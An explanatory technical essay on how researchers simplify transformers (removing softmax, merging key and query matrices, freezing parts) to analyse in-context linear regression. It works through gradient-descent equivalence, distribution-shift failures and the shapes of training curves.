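# Simplified transformers as tools for studying in-context learning

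## In-context learning and the parts that get removed

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to do a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically placed 10 to 100 demonstrations of a task before a question and let the model continue the text. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the prompt is "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and the model continues with "dog". The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, so the two finished pairs are the only indication of the task.

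GPT-3 is a transformer, the network design behind most large language models. Its parts interact so heavily during training that nobody can calculate exactly how in-context learning arises in it. Many researchers therefore work with a simplified model, which is a transformer with some parts removed, fixed or made linear so that they can analyse the rest. They can prove results about such a model and calculate its learning curves exactly. Whether those results carry over to the transformers that people use depends a good deal on which parts are missing.

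### The regression task

The French prompt is hard to interpret because GPT-3's training data included plenty of French. The pairs may have taught the model the task, or they may only have triggered a skill it already had. Brown and colleagues leave that question open. A synthetic task gives researchers more control, and the usual choice is in-context linear regression.

The prompt lists N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where N is called the context length. Each x is a list of D numbers, and each y is the single number w·x, where w is a hidden list of D coefficients. The prompt ends with a new input x′, and the model must predict w·x′. All pairs in one prompt share the same w, but w usually differs between prompts, so the model has to work it out from the pairs in that prompt. The number of different w's that occur in training is called the task diversity.

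Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with nothing removed on this task. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. They set D to 20 and drew every x and w from a standard Gaussian distribution. Least squares, the textbook method of fitting w, recovers it exactly from 20 noiseless examples. With 20 examples, the transformer's squared error divided by D was 0.02, and with 40 it fell to 0.0006. The transformer could not have achieved this by memorizing w's from training, because even the best choice among the 32 million it was trained on would leave an error of about 0.2. So the trained network carries out some form of regression on the prompt. The experiment does not show how training produced that ability, and the network has too many weights for anyone to derive the answer directly.

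### One transformer block

Theoretical work usually packs each input and its label into one column, zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and enters the new input as z′ = (x′, 0), with a zero in place of the label. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, use this layout and read the prediction from the slot that held the zero. This packing is already a simplification compared with the setup of Garg and colleagues, who fed x and y to their model as separate positions. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, object that a transformer isn't guaranteed to build the packed columns in its first layer.

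An attention layer lets each position collect information from the others. It has three weight matrices, here Q, K and V, which turn the vector at position j into a query, a key and a value:

qⱼ = Q zⱼ,  kⱼ = K zⱼ,  vⱼ = V zⱼ

The layer then scores every position i against position j by comparing i's key with j's query, where d is the length of a key:

sᵢⱼ = kᵢ · qⱼ / √d

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

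aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘⱼ)

Finally the layer adds the weighted values to what was already at position j:

zⱼ → zⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A working transformer runs several such attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. An output matrix then maps the heads' results back into the stream, though theorists usually absorb it into V. In a language model, a mask keeps each position from attending to later ones.

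Apart from such a mask, nothing in these formulas depends on order, so shuffling the examples leaves the sums unchanged. That does no harm in regression, but the meaning of a sentence depends on word order. Transformers therefore also use positional encodings, which are fixed or trained vectors that mark each token's position. Some designs instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position.

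After attention comes the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, which processes each position separately. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) gives the version used in Llama, Meta's family of language models, as C(φ(A z) ⊙ B z), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices A and B widen the vector z, usually fourfold, and C returns it to its original width. A full transformer stacks blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers and trains all their weights. By that definition, both GPT-3 and the small model of Garg and colleagues are full transformers.

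### What each removal buys

The most common step is to drop softmax and let the raw products of keys and queries weight the values directly, usually after division by N. The result is linear attention. It has practical uses too, since it makes a model faster to run, and it remains a standard object of theory: *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) builds its whole analysis on it. On the regression task, with the entries that play no role set to zero, one linear attention head predicts

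ŷ = v · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ U x′)

Here v is the number by which the value matrix scales the labels, and U is the part of the key-query product that compares inputs with each other.

The "linear" in "linear attention" refers only to the missing softmax. The prediction is cubic in the contents of the prompt, because every term in the sum multiplies a label, an example input and the new input x′. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this point explicitly in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* and treat these triple products as the real input of the model. The prediction is linear in x′ when the examples are fixed, and linear in the labels when the inputs are fixed.

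A cubic is still a polynomial, and that is where the gain lies. The average of a polynomial over Gaussian data has an exact formula. With softmax in place, exponentials appear above and below a fraction bar, and no comparable formula exists in general. Take D = 1, draw w and every x from a standard Gaussian, and combine v and U into one number c. The model then predicts c·s·w·x′, where s is the average of xᵢ² over the prompt, and its error is w·x′·(1 − c·s). Across prompts, s averages 1 and s² averages 1 + 2/N. The average squared error is therefore

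1 − 2c + c²(1 + 2/N)

The best possible weight for any context length N is c = N/(N + 2), which can be derived without training a model. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, applies the same approach in many dimensions and gives formulas for the trained weights and the error on new tasks.

The calculation also averaged the loss over all possible prompts, as if training data were unlimited. Theorists call this average the population loss. They often also assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that training becomes a differential equation. Both assumptions simplify the training, not the network, so they are easy to overlook when listing what was removed. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use both.

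Other researchers use fewer matrices. The score kᵢ·qⱼ depends on K and Q only through the product KᵀQ, so one trained matrix can replace both. In practice, keys are short, which limits each head's product to low rank. The merged key-query matrix need not have low rank, so it can represent everything the separate matrices could, and more. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, note that merged matrices are common in theory but not used in practice, because they would take too much computation.

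What merging buys is a lower degree of the loss in the weights. Consider again a single head with D = 1:

- With separate matrices the prediction contains the product v·k·q, and squaring the error gives a loss of degree six.
- With key and query merged it contains v·u, and the loss has degree four.
- With the value matrix fixed as well, a single trained factor remains and the loss is a parabola.

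In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) drop softmax, merge key and query, and set the value matrix to the identity. The loss is then quadratic in the trained weights, so gradient flow can be solved exactly. The vector of trained weights, σ, follows dσ/dt = b − Aσ, where A and b are determined by the training data and the strength of weight decay. Along each eigenvector of A, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. This solution lets Bai and Huang follow training on one particular finite dataset, without using the population loss.

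But changing the degree can change the course of training, even when both versions can express the same final answer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) mentions this effect of merging in its review of earlier work, but still merges the two matrices in a model that keeps softmax. A model can therefore use some simplifications without others, and the label "simplified transformer" does not specify which ones.

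Muşat and colleagues also keep softmax. They study the induction head, a two-layer attention circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current token and outputs what followed it. They leave out the feed-forward layers because their task, looking up the label of an item listed earlier, doesn't need them. That is a fair reason, though it limits the results to tasks that attention can solve alone. They also simplify the position codes by making each label's code a fixed transformation of its item's code, chosen before training, which gives the model a regular pattern for pairing the two. The data look the same after any rotation, and all weights start at zero.

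Under these conditions the average gradient has no preferred direction in space. Each block of a weight matrix can only become a multiple of the identity, a multiple of the fixed transformation, or a sum of the two. The model has 28D² weights (114,688 at D = 64), but 19 numbers describe the whole course of training for any D. Most of this reduction comes from symmetry that natural text does not have.

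### Three kinds of freezing

Researchers can also leave a part in the model but stop training it. They call such a part frozen, and they use the word for three quite different experiments.

In some models, the researchers set the part by hand to a useful value. Bai and Huang use an identity matrix, which passes the labels through unchanged, as regression requires, and Muşat and colleagues use position codes that link each item to its label. These results show what the rest of the network learns once the fixed part works, but not whether training would have found that value by itself.

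Other frozen parts stay at their random starting values. Dong and colleagues froze the query and key matrices of a Llama-style model this way and trained everything else. Because the frozen values are random, training these matrices was unnecessary wherever the model still succeeds. The attention scores still change during training, however, because the frozen matrices receive vectors from layers that do train. To fix the attention pattern itself, Dong and colleagues built another model, in which a random matrix mixes the positions in the same way for every input.

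Finally, a part may be frozen for only some of training. Muşat and colleagues point out that earlier proofs about induction heads used staged procedures of this type. Such a proof shows that one training schedule works, but not that ordinary training follows it. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an experimental example, which started from partly trained versions of the 160-million-weight model in Pythia, an open family of language models. With the attention heads frozen and only the feed-forward layers training, the model still memorized about 40 tokens of a passage that recurred once every 10,000 examples, roughly 80% of what it memorized when all weights were trained. The heads had already learned from ordinary text, so the result is evidence that the model could reuse them, not that attention heads need no training.

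Some weights stay constant during training even though they aren't frozen. Zhang, Singh and colleagues start certain blocks of their matrices at zero and show that gradient flow keeps them there. The short formula for ŷ above depends on these blocks staying at zero. Leaving them out changes nothing in their setting, but the argument holds only if they start at exactly zero.

### One prompt, two kinds of attention

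A small example worked by hand shows how much softmax matters. Let D = 1 and let the hidden rule be y = 2x. The examples are x = 1, 2 and −1, with labels 2, 4 and −2, and the new input is 3, so the right answer is 6. Both layers below score each example by multiplying its x by 3 and pass the labels on unchanged. The linear layer multiplies each score by its label, averages the three products, and scales the average by 1/2.

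| Example x | Label y | Score | Contribution, linear attention | Softmax weight | Contribution, softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.0474 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.9525 | 3.810 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0.0001 | −0.0002 |
| Total | | | 6 | 1 | 3.90 |

Linear attention gets the right answer, and the calculation in its column is also one step of gradient descent on the three examples, from w = 0 with step size 1/2. Softmax attention gives about 3.9, and no change to the scores could correct it, because its weights are positive and add up to one. Its output is therefore an average of the labels and cannot exceed the largest, which is 4. In the third example, the score and the label are both negative, which is good evidence for a positive slope. Linear attention counts their product in full, while softmax turns the score of −3 into a weight close to zero. Applying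 the 1/2 to the scores before the softmax moves the output slightly further from the right answer, to 3.58.

The softmax figure also assumes a mask that stops the new input from attending to itself, like the one in the attention formula of *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025). Without it, the new input would score 9 against itself and receive 95% of the weight. That weight would go to its placeholder label of zero, lowering the prediction to 0.19. The mask makes no difference for linear attention here, because the new input's score is multiplied by its zero label and adds nothing to the prediction.

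Linear attention has its own weakness in this example. The scale of 1/2 is right only because x² averages 2 over these three inputs. If every number in the prompt doubles, the rule is still y = 2x and the right answer becomes 12, but the layer returns 48, eight times its earlier output, because the output is cubic in those numbers.

The comparison somewhat understates what softmax attention can do. A trained value matrix could scale up the labels, the two kinds of attention behave more alike when scores are small, and a full transformer can use its many heads and layers to get around the ceiling, as the model of Garg and colleagues plainly did. On regression, though, the advantage of linear attention doesn't seem to depend only on the three numbers chosen for the comparison. Ott cites earlier experiments in which a single linear head matched or beat softmax attention with two heads.

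A simplified model can therefore outperform the real component on the task researchers use to study it, and a proof about one need not hold for the other. To interpret any such result, it helps to know what the researchers removed or held fixed (and, if they froze a part, in which of the three ways), what this let them prove or measure that they couldn't before, and whether they checked the result on a fuller model. That model could be a full transformer trained on the same synthetic task, or a pretrained language model, which learned from natural text and never trained on the task.

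## One linear attention layer on linear regression

The most thoroughly analysed of these models is a single linear attention layer with a merged key-query matrix and no softmax, feed-forward layer or position codes. For in-context linear regression, researchers have worked out exactly what this model computes, which weights are best and how much error remains with those weights. They usually summarize the result as the layer learning in context by gradient descent, which is correct but omits the most informative detail.

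### One gradient step from zero

The layer's prediction, as derived above, is ŷ = v · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ U x′). The new input x′ is the same in every term, so it can move out of the sum:

ŷ = x′ᵀ G b,  where b = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ and G = v Uᵀ

The examples affect the prediction only through b, which is the average of each input multiplied by its label. Everything the layer learned in training is in the D×D matrix G, which is the same for every prompt.

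Now suppose that someone fits a list of coefficients ŵ to the same examples by gradient descent, without a transformer. The loss is

L(ŵ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is (1/N) Σᵢ (ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At ŵ = 0 this equals −b. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the downhill direction by a single step size. A variant known as preconditioned gradient descent multiplies it by a matrix, which allows longer steps in some directions than in others. One step from zero with the matrix G ends at ŵ = G b, and the prediction for x′ is then x′ᵀ G b, exactly the layer's output.

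This equality holds for any G, including a random one, so a linear layer of this form takes a gradient step whatever its weights are. The interesting question is which G training produces. With enough examples, least squares gives ŵ = S⁻¹ b, where S = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ is the matrix of average products between the coordinates of the inputs. Least squares therefore computes a new matrix S⁻¹ from each prompt, while the linear layer has to use the same G for every prompt.

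### Weights set by hand and weights found by training

The idea became widely known through von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who first wrote down suitable weights by hand. Their key and query matrices keep x and discard the label. The value matrix does the reverse and also flips the label's sign, and an output matrix multiplies the result by η/N, where η is the step size. At each position j, the layer then adds

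−(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

which is minus the prediction for xⱼ after one gradient step from zero. The slot for the new label started at zero, so it now holds the prediction with the wrong sign, and a final sign change corrects that. At the example positions, each label yⱼ turns into yⱼ − ŵ·xⱼ, the part of the label that the first step failed to explain. Another layer could take the next step from there, which is how the construction extends to several layers.

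The construction proves that a linear layer can do this, but training might produce a different solution. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on continually generated new tasks, with D = 10, N = 10 and inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared it with the hand-built layer, in which they tuned only η. On 10,000 further tasks, the two layers had the same loss, made almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to changes in x′.

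Two networks can produce the same outputs through different calculations, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Multiplying one weight matrix by a constant and dividing another by it doesn't change the output, so they corrected for this before averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones. The averaged network had the same loss as both. When they tested on inputs from a wider or narrower range than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount. This is perhaps the best evidence that the two match, because few of the many methods that do well on familiar data go wrong in exactly the same way.

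These results all used the packed columns to which Sander and colleagues object. Von Oswald and colleagues also tried putting inputs and labels at separate positions, using two attention layers. The trained model matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer seems to have copied each label next to its input. Training succeeded only when that layer had softmax, so a model can learn to do the packing itself, but not with linear attention alone in this experiment.

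### Which matrix is best

Proofs followed in 2023. The best G is easiest to derive when every x and w comes from a standard Gaussian and the labels have no noise. No direction is then special, so G must be a multiple of the identity, gI. The prediction error is x′ᵀ(gS − I)w. Across prompts, S averages I and S² averages (1 + (D+1)/N) I, which gives an expected squared error of

D · [1 − 2g + g² (1 + (D+1)/N)]

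The minimum is at g = N/(N + D + 1). For D = 1 this is the N/(N + 2) found earlier.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, solved the general case, in which the coordinates of x may have different variances and may be correlated. If Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and tr Λ is the sum of their variances, the best matrix is

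G = [ (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I ]⁻¹

For large N, G is close to Λ⁻¹, which S⁻¹ also approaches in a long prompt. The second term makes G smaller, especially when N is small or the inputs vary a lot. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to regularization, the common practice of shrinking estimates based on little data.

The shrinking is uneven, however. For two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 0.25, and N = 20, the exact inverse has diagonal entries 0.25 and 4, while the best G has 0.23 and 2.11. Given a very long prompt, the layer would recover 91% of the first coefficient but only 53% of the second. The second shrinks more because a direction in which the inputs hardly vary contributes little to the average loss.

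Ahn and colleagues identified the weights with the lowest loss, but training is not guaranteed to reach them, because the loss depends on the product of v and U and is not convex. If both start at zero, for example, the gradient is zero and the weights never change. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow on the population loss does converge to the best G. Their proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the same Λ in every prompt, that the w's are standard Gaussian, and that the labels have no noise.

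The proof also requires particular starting weights. v starts at a small positive value σ, U starts as σ times a symmetric matrix with norm one and no negative eigenvalues, and the other blocks start at zero. This keeps v and U equal in norm throughout training, and the proof depends on this equality. Zhang and colleagues leave other random starting weights to future work. For standard Gaussian inputs, their final weights differ from the hand-built ones of von Oswald and colleagues only in scale.

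A parallel paper, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), reached the one-step result for a different data distribution. *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers* (Vladarean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) describes the case of independent examples as well understood and studies time series, where each observation depends on earlier ones. It proves that the best linear layer still takes one gradient step there, at least when it predicts each value from the one just before it.

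### Five coordinates and twenty examples

For example, let D = 5 and N = 20, with standard Gaussian x and w and no noise. Then (D+1)/N = 0.3, and the best G is the identity divided by 1.3. These values come from the formulas above, not from the papers.

The best possible linear layer has an expected squared error of 5 × 0.3/1.3, or about 1.15. Always guessing zero would give an error of 5, so the layer removes 77% of that error. Least squares would remove all of it.

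The remaining error arises because S is never exactly the identity in a prompt of 20 examples. Least squares corrects for the actual S, which the layer cannot do. Dividing by 1.3 makes all predictions a little too small, but it also reduces the effect of the random variation in S. Without the division, the error would be 1.5.

That compromise suits prompts of 20 examples and no others. If the test prompt has M examples, the error of the same trained layer is about 0.27 + 17.8/M:

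| Examples in the test prompt | Error of the layer trained with N = 20 | Error of a layer trained at the test length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.04 | 1.88 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | 0.27 | 0 |

With an unlimited prompt, S equals the identity and b equals w, so the examples determine w exactly. The layer still divides by 1.3, so it always predicts 77% of the correct value. Zhang and colleagues derived this effect in general form. Their error formula has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the prompt length at test time, and another in proportion to 1/N², where N is the prompt length in training. Extra examples at test time do not reduce the second term.

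Changing the scale of the inputs harms the predictions much more, because the prediction is cubic in the numbers in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that if every input in a long prompt is c times as large and w stays the same, the layer predicts about c² times the right answer. In the example with 20 training and test examples, doubling the inputs raises the error to 143, compared with 20 for guessing zero. Halving them gives an error of 0.83, compared with 1.25 for guessing zero. Least squares has an error of 0 in both cases.

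Linear attention can multiply and add but cannot divide. With D = 1, least squares divides the sum of x·y by the sum of x², so the scale cancels, whereas the layer relies on a divisor learned in training. Two recent papers show ways to add division for simple regression. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a vector by its own size. Some models trained with a penalty on large weights mainly used this mechanism, although their training targets were least-squares answers, which steered them towards it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) instead presents a hand-built transformer that reaches the exact solution with masked linear attention.

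A simpler repair is to adjust the temperature, a constant that divides the attention scores, at test time. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive its best value for a model whose attention approximates softmax. In the rescaling example, dividing the linear layer's scores by c² would also correct the error. But choosing the temperature requires knowing how the test data differ from the training data, and a single temperature can't correct different directions by different amounts.

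### Which changes the layer tolerates

Zhang and colleagues sort the possible differences between training and testing into three types. The layer copes well with a change in the task, meaning the rule that connects inputs to labels. The w in the test prompt need not resemble those in training, and the labels may contain noise or follow a nonlinear rule. As long as the inputs keep their distribution and both training and test prompts are long, the prediction approaches that of the best linear rule for the data. Part of this is plain algebra. The prediction is linear in the labels, so tripling w triples both the right answer and the prediction. (Training on w's that average to something other than zero is another matter, since linear attention alone then keeps an error it cannot remove, as *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) shows.)

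The layer can also predict well when only the distribution of the new input x′ changes. If the prompt is long and its example inputs have the same distribution as in training, G S is close to the identity, and x′ can come from almost any distribution, provided it doesn't depend on the examples. In the special case where x′ is orthogonal to every example input and G is a multiple of the identity, the layer predicts zero, which is sensible because the examples contain no information about that direction.

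The trained layer fails when the distribution of all the inputs changes, and rescaling is the simplest such change. Training on many input distributions does not fix this in the case Zhang and colleagues analysed, where each coordinate gets a new random variance in every training prompt. Gradient flow still converges to the best weights, but a single G cannot correct for a different covariance in each prompt. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average prediction is one third of the right answer, even if the training and test prompts are unlimited in length.

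The factor of one third comes from the squared error. Prompts with large variances can produce very large errors, so the best G is small, and far too small for all other prompts. In this case, the error is one third of what guessing zero would give. No choice of weights lets the layer do what the task requires, so more varied training doesn't solve the problem.

### Larger transformers under the same changes

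A full transformer need not share these limits. Garg and colleagues compared their 12-layer transformer with simple methods, including one that averages y·x and multiplies the result by x′. That method is the linear layer with G equal to the identity, and the transformer did far better. It also beat a single gradient step with the best G. At D = 20, the formula above gives that step a squared error, divided by D, of 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40, while the transformer's errors were 0.02 and 0.0006. The transformer was therefore not computing a single gradient step on the raw examples.

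Changes to the inputs lead to the same conclusion. In one test, Garg and colleagues confined all inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace and kept their average squared length the same, which doubled the variance in each remaining direction. A linear layer trained on long prompts would predict about twice the right answer, but their transformer had an error of 0.00057 after 40 examples, as low as on ordinary prompts.

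In another test, they gave each coordinate a fixed sign across all the example inputs, so the inputs no longer averaged to zero. The matrix S is then about 13 times too large in one direction, and a linear layer would overshoot by that factor there. The transformer's error was 0.004. Demir and Doğan describe shifted input means as a critical weakness of linear attention and argue that softmax's normalization makes attention more robust to them, which may partly explain the transformer's low error.

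With 40 examples, the transformer's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.043 when Garg and colleagues doubled the inputs and to 0.58 when they tripled them. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the same failure that they proved for the linear layer. Rescaling increases the error of both models, but by very different amounts. With doubled inputs, the best linear layer at D = 20 and N = 40 would do about six times worse than guessing zero, while the transformer did better than guessing zero even with tripled inputs.

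Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiments with the GPT-2 architecture, again at D = 20. A model trained on inputs with one fixed covariance handled random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the inputs were two or three times as large. Training on random covariances helped GPT-2, unlike the linear layer, but it still did worse than least squares at the largest scale. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, report that transformers similarly tolerate mild shifts but lose much of their ability under severe ones.

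Larger models can also fail under changes in the task that Zhang and colleagues proved the linear layer tolerates. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on problems with five coefficients and 20 examples, the same size as in the calculation above. When they made the hidden coefficients ten times as large, the squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸. The linear layer's error would grow by a factor of exactly 100, because the labels are larger. At a factor of three, Garg and colleagues saw a milder failure, with an error of 0.028.

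Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. They prove that a single softmax attention head cannot multiply two numbers exactly for all inputs, while linear attention can by design. Gradient descent consists largely of such products, so the exact weights of von Oswald and colleagues have no exact counterpart in one softmax head. This limitation doesn't make softmax models worse at the task on familiar data. Among softmax models with up to 64 layers, the best reached an error of about 10⁻⁸, which no single linear layer could approach.

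Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran a stricter test in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained GPT-2-style models on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space and tested them on the full space. Least squares works in this setting, but the transformers failed. The transformers failed in much the same way when w was restricted instead of the inputs. Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain what these models do.

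That conclusion holds for the textbook methods but not for gradient steps with a learned matrix, because the single linear layer would fail both tests too. If the inputs never vary in some directions, training leaves the corresponding entries of U at their starting values. If w never points in some directions, b contains only sampling noise there, and the best G is zero in those directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the transformers depend on their training distribution, but it can't distinguish a learned gradient step from another learned method. Hill and colleagues also found that prompts like those in training produced a characteristic pattern of activity inside the models, and that this pattern was closely associated with low error.

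A longer test prompt always lowers the linear layer's average error, though never below the floor set by N. But in the GPT-2-style models of Zhang and colleagues, error rose sharply as soon as the test prompt was longer than the training prompts. They suspect the cause is the position codes. The model learns these separately for each position, so a position that never occurred in training still has its random starting code. The linear layer has no position codes, so the theory does not predict this failure.

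## How fixing or merging matrices changes the training curve

Gradient flow takes the linear attention layer to the best one-step solution, but the convergence proof does not describe how the loss changes during training. The loss could fall steadily from the start, or stay flat for a long time and then drop. Sudden drops matter because they make a model's abilities hard to predict from its earlier progress. In this layer, the shape of the loss curve depends mainly on which matrices researchers train separately, although the versions compared below end up making nearly the same predictions when training data are plentiful.

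### A single trained matrix

Bai and Huang train only the merged key-query matrix, whose relevant entries form a vector σ of D(D+1) numbers. The prediction for training prompt μ is the dot product sμ·σ, where the vector sμ depends only on the prompt. Let S be the matrix with columns s₁, …, s_P for the P training prompts, y the list of right answers and γ the strength of weight decay. In full, the linear equation given earlier is

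dσ/dt = b − Aσ,  where A = SSᵀ/P + γI and b = Sy/P

Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue aᵢ, the solution is

σᵢ(t) = σᵢ(0) e^(−aᵢt) + (bᵢ/aᵢ)(1 − e^(−aᵢt))

The training loss therefore equals its final value plus a sum of terms cᵢ e^(−2aᵢt), where no cᵢ is negative. Such a sum falls fastest at the start. It can flatten once the fast directions have converged, but its fall can never speed up, so this model cannot show a plateau followed by a drop.

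The test loss can change in more ways than the training loss, because new prompts weight the errors in σ differently. With D = 10, N = 100 and weak weight decay, Bai and Huang found that training on 100 prompts lowered the test loss throughout. Training on 10 prompts raised it, even as the training loss fell almost to zero. This happens because the vector b in the equation is a combination of the columns of S, so weights that start at zero can move only within the space those columns span. With ten prompts, that space has at most 10 of the 110 dimensions. The model can fit the ten training answers there but cannot learn the general rule, so longer training only makes it memorize those answers more closely.

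Learning in this model can still be extremely slow. In a version without weight decay and with D² trained weights, Bai and Huang found that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue was about 10⁻⁷ when the number of prompts also equalled D². Learning in the corresponding direction takes on the order of ten million time units, but it is gradual throughout.

### One drop or several

Zhang, Singh and colleagues train the value weights too. They first keep key and query merged, so each head multiplies a number v by a matrix U. For standard Gaussian inputs and very small starting weights, the layer's matrix G is g(t) times the identity, with

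g(t) = E / [(1 + (D+1)/N)(E − 1) + √D/w₀²],  where E = exp(2√D t/τ)

Here w₀ is the initial size of the weights and τ sets the unit of time. The S-shaped curve stays near zero until E is comparable to 1/w₀², then rises quickly and levels off at N/(N + D + 1), the best value derived earlier. Starting with weights ten times smaller delays the rise by about 2.3τ/√D and leaves its shape unchanged.

The loss therefore has one plateau and one abrupt drop. While v is close to zero, the gradient of every entry of U is small. Once v has grown, all of U can learn, so the loss does not plateau again. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that the training equations have only two kinds of fixed point, where the gradient vanishes: all weights at zero, and the final solution.

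Keeping the key and query matrices separate changes the training curve. In the simplest version, each head has a number v and two vectors, k and q, and contributes v·kqᵀ to the matrix G. The relevant directions are the eigenvectors e₁, …, e_D of the input covariance, in order of decreasing variance. Each head can handle only one direction, so the layer needs at least D heads. The layer has a fixed point for every subset of these directions, 2^D in all. When training starts from small weights, it visits D + 1 of these fixed points, adding one direction at a time.

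At the plateau after the m-th drop, and with long prompts, the layer predicts

ŷ ≈ Σ_{d≤m} (w·e_d)(e_d·x′)

The layer gets the contribution of the top m directions right and ignores the rest. Statisticians call this method principal component regression, but they normally compute the directions from the data at hand. The layer instead learns them in training and uses the same ones for every prompt.

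In one simulation, Zhang, Singh and colleagues set D = 4 and N = 31 and gave the inputs variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along the four directions. Their formula predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14, and the simulated curves matched it well. A merged layer reaches the same final loss on these data, but in one drop. If training stopped halfway, the unmerged layer could therefore have learned to do part of the regression well while the merged layer had learned almost nothing.

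Even with separate matrices, the number of plateaus depends partly on how the attention heads are designed. Real heads use keys longer than a single number, so one head can cover several directions. With D = 8, Zhang, Singh and colleagues found eight clear plateaus when each head covered one direction, four when it covered two, and two when it covered four. All the directions in a head share one value weight, and once that weight has grown for the first direction, the head learns the others quickly. The data were the same each time, so the differences in plateau count came from the heads rather than the task.

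The main contrast remained when softmax was restored. On the same task, softmax attention with merged matrices had one abrupt drop in loss, while the version with separate matrices had several, and training slowed noticeably between them. There is no formula for the softmax curves.

### One, two and three trained numbers

The simplest case of the regression task shows the cause. In this case, D = 1, w and every x are drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the prompt is infinitely long. The layer then predicts p·w·x′, where p is the product of its trained numbers, and training only has to bring p to 1. The calculation below is not taken from any of the papers.

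Suppose that there are k trained numbers, all starting at 0.01. They stay equal, and gradient flow on half the squared error moves each of them according to

da/dt = a^(k−1) (1 − a^k)

The number of factors is one in Bai and Huang's model, two in merged attention and three with separate matrices.

| Trained factors | Time to reach p = 0.1 | Time to reach p = 0.5 | Time from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 | Time to reach p = 0.5 if each factor starts at 0.001 |
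|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Two | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Three | 98 | 99 | 2.0 | 999 |

The main rise takes about two time units in every row, and only the wait before it differs. The rise looks sudden in the last row because the wait was so long. The gradient of each factor is the error multiplied by all the other factors. When three factors start at 0.01, the other two multiply to 0.0001, so at first the factors barely change, however large the error is.

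Three factors are slower even when the product starts at the same value. Starting from one millionth, the product reaches one half at times 0.7, 6.9 and 99 with one, two and three factors, respectively.

Fixing a factor at 1 moves the model up one row, and fixing all but one factor removes the plateau. The fixed value affects the speed of learning. In the two-factor model with one factor fixed at 0.01, p takes about 6,900 time units to reach one half. Learning is very slow, but it is fastest at the start, as in Bai and Huang's model, and no sudden rise follows.

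We can also see the effect in how the product p changes during training. With one factor, dp/dt = 1 − p. With two, dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), which is the same gradient with a step size that grows with p. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) proved the matrix version for softmax attention in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*. If the two factors start in balance, training them is equivalent to training their merged product with steps that depend on the current weights. Results about merged matrices can therefore carry over to separate ones, but only after correcting for these weight-dependent steps, which most analyses don't do.

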